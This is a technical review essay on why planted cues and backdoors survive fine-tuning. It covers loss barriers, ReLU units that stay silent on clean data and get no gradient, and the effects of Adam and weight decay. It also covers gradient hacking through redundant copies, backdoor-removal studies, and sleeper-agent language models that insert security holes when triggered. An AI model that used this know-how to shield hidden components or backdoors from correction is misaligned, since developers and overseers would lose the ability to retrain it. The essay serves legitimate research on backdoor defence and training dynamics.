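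Lubana and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to change a network's mechanism. They suggest that training must cross a barrier when the wanted feature and the cue differ in complexity. But the clean images contain no cue, so the part of the network that detects the cue may be inactive on them. That part would then stay in place even without a barrier.

The accuracy on clean images fits this second explanation. Networks that still relied on the box scored 75.7% on these images, and those produced by the new method scored 74.1%, so ignoring the box did not improve performance on the task that ordinary fine-tuning was optimising. However, Lubana and colleagues did not measure the gradient reaching the detector, so the detector's inactivity on these images is an inference. Parts of an ordinary photograph might activate it slightly.

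The gap between 23.6% and 73.4% does not establish which explanation is correct, because both extra terms use images with cues, so the new method changed the data as well as encouraging a barrier. Lubana and colleagues also tested the method with each term removed. The table gives the accuracy with random cues for networks whose original training set had cues on 60% of images.

| Fine-tuning method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Dominoes |
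|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 23.6% | 12.8% | 43.8% |
| Connectivity-based | 73.4% | 36.4% | 67.5% |
| Without the barrier term | 69.3% | 17.5% | 63.2% |
| Without the invariance term | 68.8% | 36.5% | 41.8% |

Without the barrier term, most of the improvement remains on CIFAR-10 and Dominoes, but most of it disappears on CIFAR-100. Even on CIFAR-100, the term has an effect that doesn't depend on barriers, because it computes a loss on images with cues, which sends a gradient to the weights that detect those cues. A better control would fine-tune on images with random cues, which would activate the detector and make it misleading without rewarding a barrier. None of the compared methods did this.

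A barrier can hold back fine-tuning only if it appears in the loss that fine-tuning minimizes, which here is the loss on clean images. Lubana and colleagues tested their paths on all four kinds of image, but they state their result about straight lines, before and after fine-tuning, for images with cues. They draw no separate conclusion about a barrier on clean images, so their stated result does not show whether there was one.

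The effect of a large learning rate is also ambiguous. In a longer experiment with 100 passes through cue-free images, networks fine-tuned at small or medium learning rates kept relying on the cue. Networks fine-tuned at a large learning rate stopped relying on it, and there was a barrier on the straight line between them and the original network. Larger, noisier steps help training cross barriers, but they also disturb weights throughout the network, including those that receive no useful gradient, and they speed up weight decay.

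Fine-tuning on only 2,500 clean images with a large learning rate also removed the reliance on the cue, but accuracy on clean images was poor. Lubana and colleagues compare this to training from scratch, which reached 47.5% accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 images. The cue detector may have disappeared because fine-tuning erased most of what the network had learned.

### Sentence classifiers and language models

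In the experiments reported in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), the unwanted feature was active throughout training. The paper compares classifiers fine-tuned from the same language model, BERT. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the output layer. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier can often get this right by checking whether the sentences share the same words, but the rule fails on pairs such as "the dog scared the cat" and "the dog was scared by the cat".

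Juneja and colleagues used a test set full of such exceptions to pick out the five best and five worst classifiers. Straight lines between two good classifiers, or between two bad ones, were mostly free of barriers. Lines between a good and a bad one crossed a barrier in the loss on ordinary validation examples, which resemble the training data. The researchers found similar clusters in a task about paraphrased questions. When they used an algorithm to match units between networks, the units were already in the same order, so a simple difference in unit order is unlikely to explain the barriers.

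Juneja and colleagues also followed the paraphrase classifiers through fine-tuning. Bad classifiers near the edge of their cluster tended to drift towards the good cluster, but those near the centre became more entrenched. They conclude that the clusters are separate local minima that can trap training. This is stronger evidence for a trap than the fine-tuning results with planted cues, because the barrier appears on data like the training data, where the unwanted rule is active.

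These barriers were measured only along straight lines, and a curved path might avoid them. Training also puts little pressure on a network to replace a word-matching rule that is usually right on the training data. On the special test set, the loss halfway between two bad classifiers was clearly lower than at either end, although accuracy did not always improve. Somewhat better networks therefore existed on the same side of the barrier as the bad classifiers, but training had not settled on them.

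More recent measurements on language models mostly concern model merging, which averages the weights of several models. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model have much lower straight-line barriers between them than models trained independently. It also reports that averaging works better when the models share internal mechanisms.

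*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured barriers between models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. The barriers grew with longer training but stayed below 0.35, even for heavily overfitted models. The paper suggests that LoRA's restricted changes keep the models in the same low-loss region.

These studies compare models with different random starts, optimisers or fine-tuning runs. None compares a language model containing a known harmful circuit with a version of that model after training has removed the circuit.

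### When a straight-line barrier could explain persistence

In Lubana and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, networks that had seen the cue in every training image stopped relying on it, even at small learning rates. They had learned nothing useful about the photographs themselves, so clean images produced large errors and a strong gradient. Gradient descent changed their mechanism even though a barrier lay on the straight line between the original and fine-tuned networks. At small and medium learning rates, networks that had also seen images without cues kept their mechanism, and there was no barrier between their weights before and after fine-tuning.

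In these runs, there was a barrier when the mechanism changed but not when it stayed the same. That makes sense if the barrier reflects how differently the two networks work. These results provide little evidence about what would have happened on the way to a solution that training never reached.

A low-loss curved path between two networks does not show that training should have removed the mechanism. Most of these experiments join networks with roughly equal loss, so nothing drives gradient descent along the path. If a component raises the training loss, the network that contains it should be compared with a lower-loss network without it. Training is trapped only if every path out crosses a loss barrier. Of these studies, only Zhang and colleagues' proof establishes a barrier on every path, and it covers equally good solutions in a two-unit network.

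## Missing gradients: components that stay silent on the training data

If photographs without boxes never activated the detectors for the planted box, fine-tuning on those photographs gave the detectors no gradient.

### Why a silent unit gets no gradient

A hypothetical ReLU unit detects a trigger. Its input t is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. The unit computes z = wt + b, outputs h = max(0, z), and adds a·h to the network's output. With w = 2, b = −1 and a = 3, the unit adds 3 to the output when the trigger is present (z = 1) and nothing when it is absent (z = −1).

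By the chain rule, the slope for each weight is a product of the effects along the path from that weight to the loss. Let δ be the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output, and let s be the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. Then

slope for a = δ·h
slope for w = δ·a·s·t
slope for b = δ·a·s

On an example without the trigger, h and s are both zero, so all three slopes are exactly zero, even if the network makes a large error (a large δ). The average slopes over a batch of such examples are therefore also zero. If the loss is half the squared error, the correct output is 0 and the rest of the network adds nothing, then on a triggered example δ is 3 and the slopes are 3, 9 and 9.

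*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient for a weight from unit u to unit v as the product of three factors: the output of u, the slope of v's response, and the error signal that reaches v from later layers. If one of these factors is zero on every training example, the weight gets no gradient. The separate corrections that gradually weaken an active harmful component therefore do not reach a silent one.

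A unit can have no effect on the output at the current weights and still receive a gradient. Suppose the unit fired on ordinary examples but its output weight a was 0. The slope for a would be δ·h, which is not zero, so training would soon change a and then w and b as well. The trigger unit stays silent because z is so far below zero on ordinary examples that a small change to any weight leaves it there. The suggestion in *Obstacles to gradient hacking* to shield a subnetwork by multiplying its output by zero likewise works only if the zero is fixed, because a trainable weight would get a gradient of its own.

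Many language models use smooth variants of ReLU, such as GELU, whose slope approaches zero as the input becomes very negative but does not become exactly zero for all negative inputs. At z = −1 the slope of GELU is about −0.08, so the trigger unit would get a gradient from ordinary text. At z = −6 it is about −0.00000004 (own calculation). In such models, a component is nearly silent only when its input is far below zero.

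### How ordinary data can change triggered behaviour

The behaviour of a silent component also depends on weights that it shares with active parts of the network, and training does change those. Let g_ord be the gradient of the loss on ordinary data and g_trig the gradient of the loss on triggered data, both at the current weights. One step of gradient descent on ordinary data moves the weights by −η·g_ord, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the change in the triggered loss is the movement of each weight times its slope on triggered data, added up over all weights:

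change in triggered loss ≈ −η × (g_ord · g_trig)

The dot in the brackets is the dot product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. When it is positive, training on ordinary data also lowers the triggered loss, and when it is negative, that training makes the triggered behaviour worse.

Suppose two shared weights have slopes of 0.2 and −0.1 on ordinary data, and 0.5 and 0.3 on triggered data. Two weights inside the silent component each have a slope of 0 on ordinary data and 9 on triggered data. The dot product of the two sets of slopes is 0.10 − 0.03 + 0 + 0 = 0.07, so at a learning rate of 0.001, one step on ordinary data lowers the triggered loss by 0.00007. One step on triggered data would lower it by about 0.16, over two thousand times as much (own calculation, with invented slopes). Nearly all of that larger drop would come from the component's own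 weights, which get no gradient from ordinary data.

In a real network the product is rarely exactly zero. A trigger detector usually receives a signal t that earlier layers compute from the text, and later layers turn the detector's output into a prediction. These earlier and later layers also process ordinary examples. The product would be zero only if no weights mattered to both triggered and ordinary examples, or if the contributions of the shared weights cancelled exactly.

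The product of the two gradients can still be tiny. Two random directions in a space of a billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00003 (own calculation), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The gradients of one network are not random directions, so the size and even the sign of their product must be measured. These determine whether fine-tuning on clean data starts to weaken a backdoor.

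The rule describes a single small step of plain gradient descent. Over a long run, the product changes as the shared weights move. It also shrinks as training on ordinary data converges, because the average g_ord approaches zero. After that, only batch-to-batch noise moves the shared weights. With Adam, the step Adam takes replaces η·g_ord in the formula.

Changes in shared weights can also activate the unit. If earlier layers shift so that t becomes 0.6 on some ordinary text, z rises to 0.2 and the unit adds 0.6 to the output. The unit now gets a gradient, and if the addition raises the loss on that text, gradient descent starts to remove it.

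### Active components with a vanishing gradient

A component can be active on every training example and still get almost no gradient if the network already fits the data. In a classifier, let m be the margin by which the correct class's score exceeds the combined score of the others. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is then −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)), which is about −0.00005 at m = 10.

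*Thoughts on gradient hacking* quotes a similar argument from Hubinger, who expects a deceptive model to have basically perfect loss, so that the loss puts no pressure on it. But this lack of pressure applies to the whole network, and a new example that the network gets wrong restores the gradient even if the trigger is absent. If a network has almost no training loss, none of its components can be raising that loss much.

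Small slopes hinder Adam less, because its steps stay close to full length until the slope is as small as the constant ε. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) calculates that, with the usual ε of 0.00000001, the slope gets that small at a margin of about 18.4.

Rounding can stop learning before that. In the common 32-bit number format, adding anything much smaller than 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. The standard code computes the probability of the correct class as 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, and subtracts 1 to get the slope. According to Barron and colleagues, this slope rounds to zero at a margin of about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic. In bf16, a 16-bit format, the limit is 5.5, where the network gives the correct class a probability of 99.6% (own calculation).

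Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that this rounding can stop a network from learning a general solution. They trained small networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. Accuracy on unseen sums stopped improving when the slopes of many training examples began rounding to zero, and this happened earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. Setting the correct-class slopes to zero by hand had much the same effect. When the networks trained on 40% of all pairs, accuracy on the rest stayed at chance level. Replacing the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, with a version that avoids the rounding let the same networks generalise even without weight decay.

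The zero slopes in these networks could be mistaken for a sign of silent components. Recalculating the slopes at higher precision distinguishes active components from silent ones, because only the active components' slopes become nonzero. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* discusses whether a network could exploit rounding to shield part of itself. The rounding that Prieto and colleagues describe is not selective enough for that, because it removes an example's correct-class slope for every weight and leaves the wrong-class slopes in place.

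Adam takes a large step when a gradient returns after a long period at zero. During that period, v, the running average of the squared gradients, decays towards zero, so Adam divides the returning gradient by a very small number. Barron and colleagues trace sudden spikes in the training loss to this mechanism. In one of their tasks, a spike cut accuracy on unseen examples from 61% to 23%, while networks trained with corrected code reached 85%.

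The same arithmetic applies to a component that is silent on almost all the data. With Adam's default settings, a single batch containing the trigger immediately moves each of the component's weights by about 3.2 times the learning rate. The running average m keeps moving them in the same direction over the following steps, for a total of about 32 times the learning rate, or 0.03 at a learning rate of 0.001 (own calculation). The size of the slope hardly matters, provided it is well above ε. A few stray triggers in a large dataset can therefore change a component far out of proportion to their share of the data.

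### Dead and duplicated units

A dead unit is a ReLU unit whose input is negative on every example, so the derivation for the trigger unit also applies to it. But the trigger unit is dead only on the training data, so it can still do harm on other inputs, unlike a unit that is dead on every possible input.

The loss around a dead unit is flat, with no barrier. Changing the unit's weights does not change the loss until the unit starts to fire, so there is no gradient towards firing even if that would be useful. Joudaki and colleagues prove that the incoming weights stay fixed while the unit is inactive. Their proof assumes that the unit is inactive, so it does not rule out new data or a change in earlier layers reactivating it.

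They also prove a similar result for duplicated units. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights compute the same output and receive the same error signal, so every step changes them identically. Their weights get gradients, but the difference between the two units gets none. The random choice of batches usually pushes a network off a saddle point, but it can't separate duplicates because both units are trained on the same batch. Momentum and Adam don't separate them either if their running averages start out equal. The proof extends to groups of units whose individual weights differ but whose summed connections match. Weight decay can disturb these groups, but it shrinks exact copies by the same factor, so they stay identical.

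Joudaki and colleagues tested this by training a network, doubling its width with copied units, and continuing to train. The copies stayed together under SGD. Dropout, which switches off random units at each step, separated them, as did adding random noise to the gradient. In a simple network, one step with noise 1% the size of the gradient started the separation. A vision transformer, an image model built like a language model, also left the duplicated state after a small disturbance but did not move far from it. The researchers describe many of these states as saddle-like.

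Such units also appear without anyone planting them. Joudaki and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 40 image tasks in a row, and the share of dead or duplicated units rose as accuracy on the new tasks fell. These units make it harder for the network to learn, but they don't necessarily keep a harmful component in place. For example, two copies of an active harmful unit still get the gradient that weakens them both.

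### Can redundant copies shield each other?

A commenter on *Obstacles to gradient hacking* suggested that redundancy could protect a harmful mechanism. If either of two pieces of logic in a network can produce a certain output on its own, changing a weight in only one of them leaves the output the same. The gradient for each weight in either piece should therefore be close to zero.

Leo Gao, who wrote the post, replied with a short proof that this fails. Let f₁ and f₂ be the outputs of the two copies and C(f₁, f₂) the function that combines them. C must be continuous, and smooth except at isolated places. For agreement to shield both copies, the slopes of C with respect to f₁ and f₂ must both be zero wherever f₁ = f₂. Let g(x) = C(x, x), the combined output when both copies output x. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum of the two slopes of C, which is zero for every x. So g is constant,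 and as long as the copies agree, what they compute does not affect the rest of the network.

The proof still holds with a penalty for disagreement between the copies. If C = ½(f₁ + f₂) − K(f₁ − f₂)², a large K means that any mismatch greatly reduces C. But when the copies agree, the second term has zero slope and the first has a slope of ½ for each copy, so gradient descent moves both copies together.

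Gao's proof rules out a general-purpose shield, where C is flat at every value on which the copies could agree. But a shield needs C to be flat only at the values the copies actually take on the training data, so saturation at a single point is still possible. For example, C = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) is a smooth version of "either one is enough". The slope for f₁ is 1 − f₂ and the slope for f₂ is 1 − f₁, so both are zero when both copies are fully on, at 1. C still depends on the copies, since it is 0 when both are off and 1 when both are on.

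That loophole is more stable for useful components than for harmful ones. If both copies slip to 0.99, each has a slope of 0.01. When a higher C lowers the loss, gradient descent pushes both copies back towards 1. When a higher C raises the loss, the point where both slopes vanish is a peak in the loss. Gradient descent then pushes both copies further down, and the slope grows as they fall. At a learning rate of 0.001, they drop from 0.99 to 0.5 in about 3,900 steps (own calculation, treating f₁ and f₂ as the trainable numbers).

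A sharp cutoff shields a harmful pair better. Suppose both copies suppress a useful ReLU unit whose input is 1 − 2f₁ − 2f₂. The input is −3 when both copies are at 1 and −1 when one is deleted, so the unit is off either way and passes no gradient back to the copies. Deleting both would switch it on and lower the loss. The copies therefore raise the training loss but get no gradient, provided that the unit is off on every training example and the copies have no other effect. A single copy would be shielded just as well, since an input of −1 is already negative. The second copy only prevents the harm from showing up in a test that deletes one part at a time.

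Training seems unlikely to create this arrangement. As the first copy grows from 0 to 0.5, it gradually weakens the useful unit, which raises the loss, and the gradient pushes the copy back toward 0. The copy would have to grow while it was still useful, or jump past the cutoff in one large step.

Weight decay can also break this arrangement. It shrinks both copies, and once f₁ + f₂ falls below 0.5, the useful unit starts to fire and the gradient removes what is left of the harmful pair. If the copies were suppressing a harmful unit instead, the gradient would oppose the decay at 0.5 and keep the sum there.

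### What weight decay does to a silent component

Weight decay does not depend on the examples, so it reaches silent components too. In AdamW, which keeps the decay separate from the gradient, each step multiplies a silent weight by

1 − learning rate × decay coefficient

The weight therefore shrinks exponentially, with a half-life of about 0.693 / (learning rate × decay coefficient) steps. A ReLU unit's effect depends on the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. If both shrink, along with the bias, the effect halves in half as many steps.

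| Learning rate | Decay coefficient | Half-life of a silent weight | Half-life of a two-layer effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 693 steps | 347 steps |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 6,900 steps | 3,500 steps |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 69,000 steps | 35,000 steps |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 693,000 steps | 347,000 steps |

We calculated these figures ourselves. Barron and colleagues use the settings in the top row for their small networks, and 0.1 is the typical weight decay coefficient for language models. After 10,000 steps, practically nothing of a silent component remains at the top-row settings, while 90% of each weight and 82% of the two-layer effect remain at the third-row settings.

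The set-up can change these figures considerably. If biases are exempt from weight decay, as they are in many training programs, the trigger unit's w falls from 2 to 1 in one half-life while b stays at −1. Then z is 0 even when the trigger is present, so the unit no longer works.

The definition of the coefficient also varies. In Loshchilov and Hutter's original formula, the base learning rate does not multiply the decay, so a coefficient of 0.1 would remove a tenth of every weight at each step. They also found that longer runs work best with weaker decay, so a longer run may leave about as much of a silent component as a short one if the developers weaken the decay to match.

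The learning rate usually falls during a run, and weight decay weakens with it. Over 100,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a silent weight keeps 37% of its size if the learning rate stays constant, and 61% if it follows the common cosine schedule, which falls smoothly from the peak to zero. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* describes newer variants that also scale the coefficient in proportion to the learning rate. With the same peak values, these would leave 69% (own calculation).

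Even a faint gradient can hold a weight in place against AdamW's decay. Barron and colleagues show that a weight stops moving when Adam's scaled step, m/(√v + ε), equals the decay coefficient times the weight and points the other way. For a weight of 0.1 and a coefficient of 0.1, the scaled step has to be 0.01. Without noise, a gradient of about 10⁻¹⁰ is enough. With noise from batch to batch, the average gradient has to be about 1% as large as the noise (own calculation). A component that is slightly useful on the training data can therefore persist indefinitely under the same decay that removes a silent one.

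A silent weight shrinks much faster when the penalty on large weights is added to the loss and passed through Adam than it does under AdamW. The penalty then provides the weight's only gradient. Adam divides this gradient by its recent size, which cancels the decay coefficient, so the weight moves by close to the full learning rate at each step, however weak the penalty is. At a learning rate of 0.001, a silent weight of 0.1 halves in about 70 steps, compared with 6,900 under AdamW with a coefficient of 0.1 (own calculation). If the component was active until recently, Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, still reflects the older, larger gradients, and the fast shrinking begins only after they have faded.

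*Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks* (2018) analyses this case for ReLU units that rarely fire, assuming that the penalty dominates their gradient. The number of steps needed to shrink a weight to a small size δ grows like log(1/δ) for SGD with momentum but only like log log(1/δ) for Adam. Shrinking a weight to a millionth instead of a thousandth doubles log(1/δ) but raises log log(1/δ) by only about a third (own calculation).

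Image networks show the same tendency. According to *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Adam with a penalty in the loss tends to prune selective features, those that respond to few inputs. A trigger detector is an extreme case. Loshchilov and Hutter noted in 2017 that common software libraries implemented only the loss penalty, often calling it weight decay. An older experiment described as "Adam with weight decay" may therefore have removed silent components about a hundred times faster than AdamW would have.

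## What fine-tuning backdoored networks shows about silent components

Researchers can use backdoors to test whether silent components survive training. An attacker usually plants a backdoor by adding training examples that pair a trigger with the wrong answer, such as a road sign with a Post-it note on it, labeled as a different sign. Researchers who plant a backdoor know what it does and which input triggers it. They can then fine-tune the network on clean data, which rarely or never activates the backdoor, and see how much of it is left. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the network gives the attacker's answer.

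A backdoor normally doesn't increase the loss on clean data, so its survival doesn't mean that gradient descent failed to lower the training loss. The attacker used gradient descent to build the backdoor, training the network on triggered examples until it worked. A harmful component that forms on ordinary data, by contrast, has to be active on some of that data while it grows, and may never become as silent as a backdoor.

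### Units that are inactive on clean data

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) planted backdoors in three ReLU networks. A particular pair of sunglasses made a face recogniser identify anyone as one chosen person. A noise pattern made a speech recogniser classify each spoken digit as the next digit, and a Post-It note made a traffic sign detector misidentify the type of sign. They argued that the units responsible are inactive on clean inputs, so fine-tuning on clean data gives them almost no gradient and leaves them as they were. The derivation for the hypothetical trigger unit uses the same reasoning.

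Liu and colleagues recorded the average output of each unit in a late layer on clean inputs, then removed units one at a time, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy had dropped by about 4%. Attack success fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The backdoors therefore relied heavily on units that clean inputs hardly activate. But they did not measure gradients, and a unit with a low average output may still fire on a few clean examples.

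They also built a second version of each network, with the backdoor confined to units that clean inputs do activate. If being inactive on clean inputs protects a backdoor, fine-tuning should leave the backdoor in the first version and remove it from the second.

| Network | Ordinary backdoor, before | After fine-tuning | Backdoor in active units, before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
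| Faces | 100% | 0% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Speech | 77.0% | 43.5% | 78.0% | 52.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 89.9% | 41.9% |

Only the traffic sign results fit the prediction. The speech results are slightly opposite to it. The face recognition results contradict it, because fine-tuning completely removed the ordinary backdoor. The paper's plot of inactive units comes from this same face recognition network.

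Changes to weights in other layers may explain the discrepancy. By the first-order rule, they can weaken a backdoor even if its own inactive units, which sit in one layer, get no gradient. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that treats gradients at right angles to those of the ordinary task as a key characteristic of backdoors. That would make the indirect effect small, but it evidently was not small in the face recogniser.

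The speech network gives better evidence that the backdoor relied on silent components. The attack still succeeded 43.5% of the time after fine-tuning alone, 13% after pruning alone, and 2% after pruning followed by fine-tuning. Pruning must have removed something that fine-tuning could not change, or changed too slowly.

This experiment is harder to repeat than it looks. *TARE* (2026) first set the chosen units' weights to zero once and then fine-tuned, but gradient descent made the weights nonzero again, so the "pruned" network was just an ordinary fine-tuned one. All 153 units stayed silent only after *TARE* also zeroed the scale and offset applied to each unit's output.

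### Backdoors in units that also do ordinary work

Some backdoors do not use inactive units. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studied a clean-label attack on spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses. In a clean-label attack, every altered training example keeps its correct label. The researchers removed the least active units of a late layer until clean accuracy had dropped by four percentage points. In three settings attack success did not change, and in the others it fell by at most 28 points, with large uncertainty. Their explanation is that the network had to learn the trigger with units it already used for clean examples. The pruning results fit that explanation, but they would also fit a backdoor in a different layer.

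Inactivity on clean data is now one of several criteria for identifying backdoor units. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes later defences that look for other signs, such as sensitivity to adversarial noise.

Fine-tuning on clean data may even help preserve a backdoor. In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) planted clean-label backdoors in networks that classify software as harmless or malicious, so that malicious programs with the trigger would pass as harmless. They then fine-tuned the networks on a clean tenth of the training data. Across two datasets and four poisoning rates, attack success changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, and in seven of the eight cases it rose slightly.

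For one of the two datasets, the attack builds its trigger from feature values typical of harmless programs. Clean harmless files therefore contain pieces of the trigger and are correctly classified as "harmless". Weights that react to those pieces would then lower the training loss, and gradient descent would keep them for the same reason it kept the rule "white means dog". This is an inference from how the attack works. The researchers measured how the units' activity shifts when the trigger is present, which does not establish why fine-tuning failed.

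They also tried adding random noise to all the weights before fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues had suggested in 2018 as a way to make a network forget. The network often returned to its backdoored behaviour. Clean data cannot rebuild a silent component once noise has broken it, so if attack success fell after the noise and then recovered, the result is evidence against the backdoor being silent. If the noise was too weak to break the backdoor, a silent component would have survived too.

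### Do backdoored networks sit in a bad minimum?

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, offer an explanation closer to a loss barrier. They conjecture that a network that learns both clean and triggered examples ends up in a sharper minimum, where the loss curves more steeply, and that SGD can fail to escape it.

They planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers and fine-tuned them for 100 passes over a clean set about 1% the size of the training data. The table gives their results for BadNets, an attack that stamps a fixed pattern on training images and changes their labels. Curvature here means the largest curvature of the clean-data loss in any direction.

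| Weights trained | Method | Curvature | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 573.8 | 100% | 93.0% |
| Whole network | SGD | 4.4 | 4.9% | 85.9% |
| Last layer | SGD | 556.1 | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Last layer | Natural gradient | 2.8 | 1.9% | 88.3% |

Three other attacks gave much the same pattern. The backdoor disappeared whenever the curvature fell, as the conjecture predicts, but this is a correlation. Curvature describes the loss only near one set of weights, so it doesn't show how the loss changes between that set and a better one.

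In the second row, ordinary SGD on the whole network removed the backdoor, which counts against the idea of a trap. Clean accuracy also dropped by seven points, so part of the effect may have been general forgetting. A sharp minimum may even be easier to leave than a flat one, because gradient descent overshoots in any direction where the learning rate times the curvature is greater than 2. At the learning rate of 0.01 used here, that product was 5.7 at the start (own calculation). If the loss on the fine-tuning images curves as steeply, steps at this learning rate push the weights out of the minimum.

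The backdoor survived SGD when only the last layer was trained. Karim and colleagues attribute this to a bad local minimum, but that cannot be strictly right, because the usual classification loss is convex in the last layer's weights when the other layers are fixed, so it has no bad local minima.

A weak gradient is a more plausible explanation for why the backdoor survives fine-tuning. The frozen layers still detect the trigger, but if clean images hardly activate the features that respond to it, the last-layer weights on those features get almost no gradient. The natural gradient method divides the gradient by an estimate of the curvature, which lengthens the steps along flat directions and would speed up this kind of slow change. The method's success therefore fits a nearly silent backdoor or slow removal at least as well as it fits a loss barrier.

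### The "backdoor region"

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, also describe fine-tuning as trapped, in a "backdoor region" around the original weights. They fine-tuned image classifiers with four kinds of backdoor, using all the clean data available so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure. They then measured the loss on clean images and the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger still produces the attacker's answer. They measured both along the straight line from the backdoored weights (t = 0) through the fine-tuned weights (t = 1) to twice that distance (t = 2).

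From t = 0 to t = 1 the clean loss fell steadily. The backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets, so fine-tuning had left three of the four backdoors working. Between t = 1 and t = 2 the backdoor loss rose sharply and attack success dropped, while the clean loss hardly changed.

These curves show no loss barrier. Clean fine-tuning minimises only the clean loss, which fell until t = 1 and stayed nearly level after that. The edge of the backdoor region appears only in the backdoor loss, which fine-tuning never computes. Training stopped before reaching that edge because moving further would barely have reduced the clean loss.

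Wei and colleagues explain the shape of the backdoor loss by assuming that the original weights are at a minimum of it. The slope there is zero, so a small move in any direction barely weakens the backdoor, and the damage grows roughly with the square of the distance. In this argument the gradient on triggered data vanishes, whereas in Liu and colleagues' argument the gradient on clean data does. Either would make the product in the first-order rule zero. A backdoor could therefore resist the first steps of clean fine-tuning even if none of its units were silent.

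Wei and colleagues propose a defence that pushes some of the weights as far as possible from where they started while keeping the clean loss low. Against seven attacks, it matched and often beat eight existing defences. Training can therefore turn a backdoored network into one without the backdoor that still works well on clean data, but the ordinary clean loss provides little push in that direction.

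### The same fine-tuning on different backdoors

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) compared different kinds of backdoor under the same fine-tuning. They took networks trained to classify German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on a much smaller set of Belgian ones. A BadNets backdoor faded slowly, but a handcrafted backdoor, which an attacker makes by editing a trained network's weights directly, was gone after one pass through the data. They compared only one example of each, so the contrast may not hold in general.

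Silence does not predict this difference, because two backdoors that were both silent on Belgian signs should both have lasted. The handcrafted one must have relied on weights that the new data changed, perhaps because its maker had altered units that the network already used for other functions. A bad minimum does not explain the difference either, since the task was new and the starting weights were unlikely to be at a minimum of the new loss. Slow removal describes the BadNets curve well enough but does not explain why the handcrafted one vanished so fast.

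Wei and colleagues' argument is a better explanation. Training on poisoned data pushes the backdoor loss down to a minimum, where small changes in the weights do little damage. Editing weights by hand may not reach such a minimum, so even a small change may break a handcrafted backdoor. The handcrafted backdoor may also have been weaker to begin with. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy, triggered images reduced accuracy to 10.1% with BadNets and to 19.6% with the handcrafted attack.

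The paper's own attack builds the backdoor into the network's architecture. An extra connection from the input image to a later layer is designed to add nothing unless the trigger is present. This backdoor survived fine-tuning. It also survived retraining from random weights on a different dataset, which removed the other two kinds. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also found that training can disable some versions of the design, for instance when the network learns to copy the backdoor's signal and subtract it. They warn that this is more likely when the backdoor often activates on images without the trigger.

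This is the clearest case of silence protecting a harmful part, because the builders designed that part to be silent. But training cannot change its trigger detector, which is a fixed formula. In an ordinary network, the detector is made of trainable weights, so it can drift until it is no longer silent.

The speed of fine-tuning matters too. *TARE* reports that after one fine-tuning procedure, the average attack success rate was 1.5% for backdoors from a standard benchmark and 36.9% for backdoors the researchers planted themselves. They also tested a defence that trains the backdoored network to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself. The defence failed in all 14 cases when the copy was fine-tuned at a learning rate that left its backdoor intact, but worked in 13 when the copy had lost its backdoor.

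If a backdoor survives fine-tuning at one learning rate but not another, either gradients from clean data change some of the weights the backdoor depends on, or weight decay is shrinking it.

### Backdoors in language models

Clean fine-tuning can leave a language model's backdoor almost untouched. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), one pass over clean data left average attack success at 99% across 17 backdoored models. A targeted edit to the first six layers brought attack success below 10% in 14 of them, while accuracy stayed within five points and perplexity, a measure of the loss on text, within 5%. These 14 models therefore had versions without the backdoor at nearly the same loss. Since that loss was not clearly lower, minimizing the loss on clean data would do little to move the weights there, whether or not there was a barrier on the way.

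The best-known study of such backdoors is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to insert security holes into code when a trigger was present. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), by Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, reports that these backdoors stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration, the models inserted slightly more security holes after this training than before, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be noise or a sign of improved ability. The result shows that the backdoors survived but doesn't explain why. In their own experiment on a seven-billion-parameter coding model, Zhan and colleagues found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning cut attack success from 100% to 20% and that later reinforcement learning left it at 20%.

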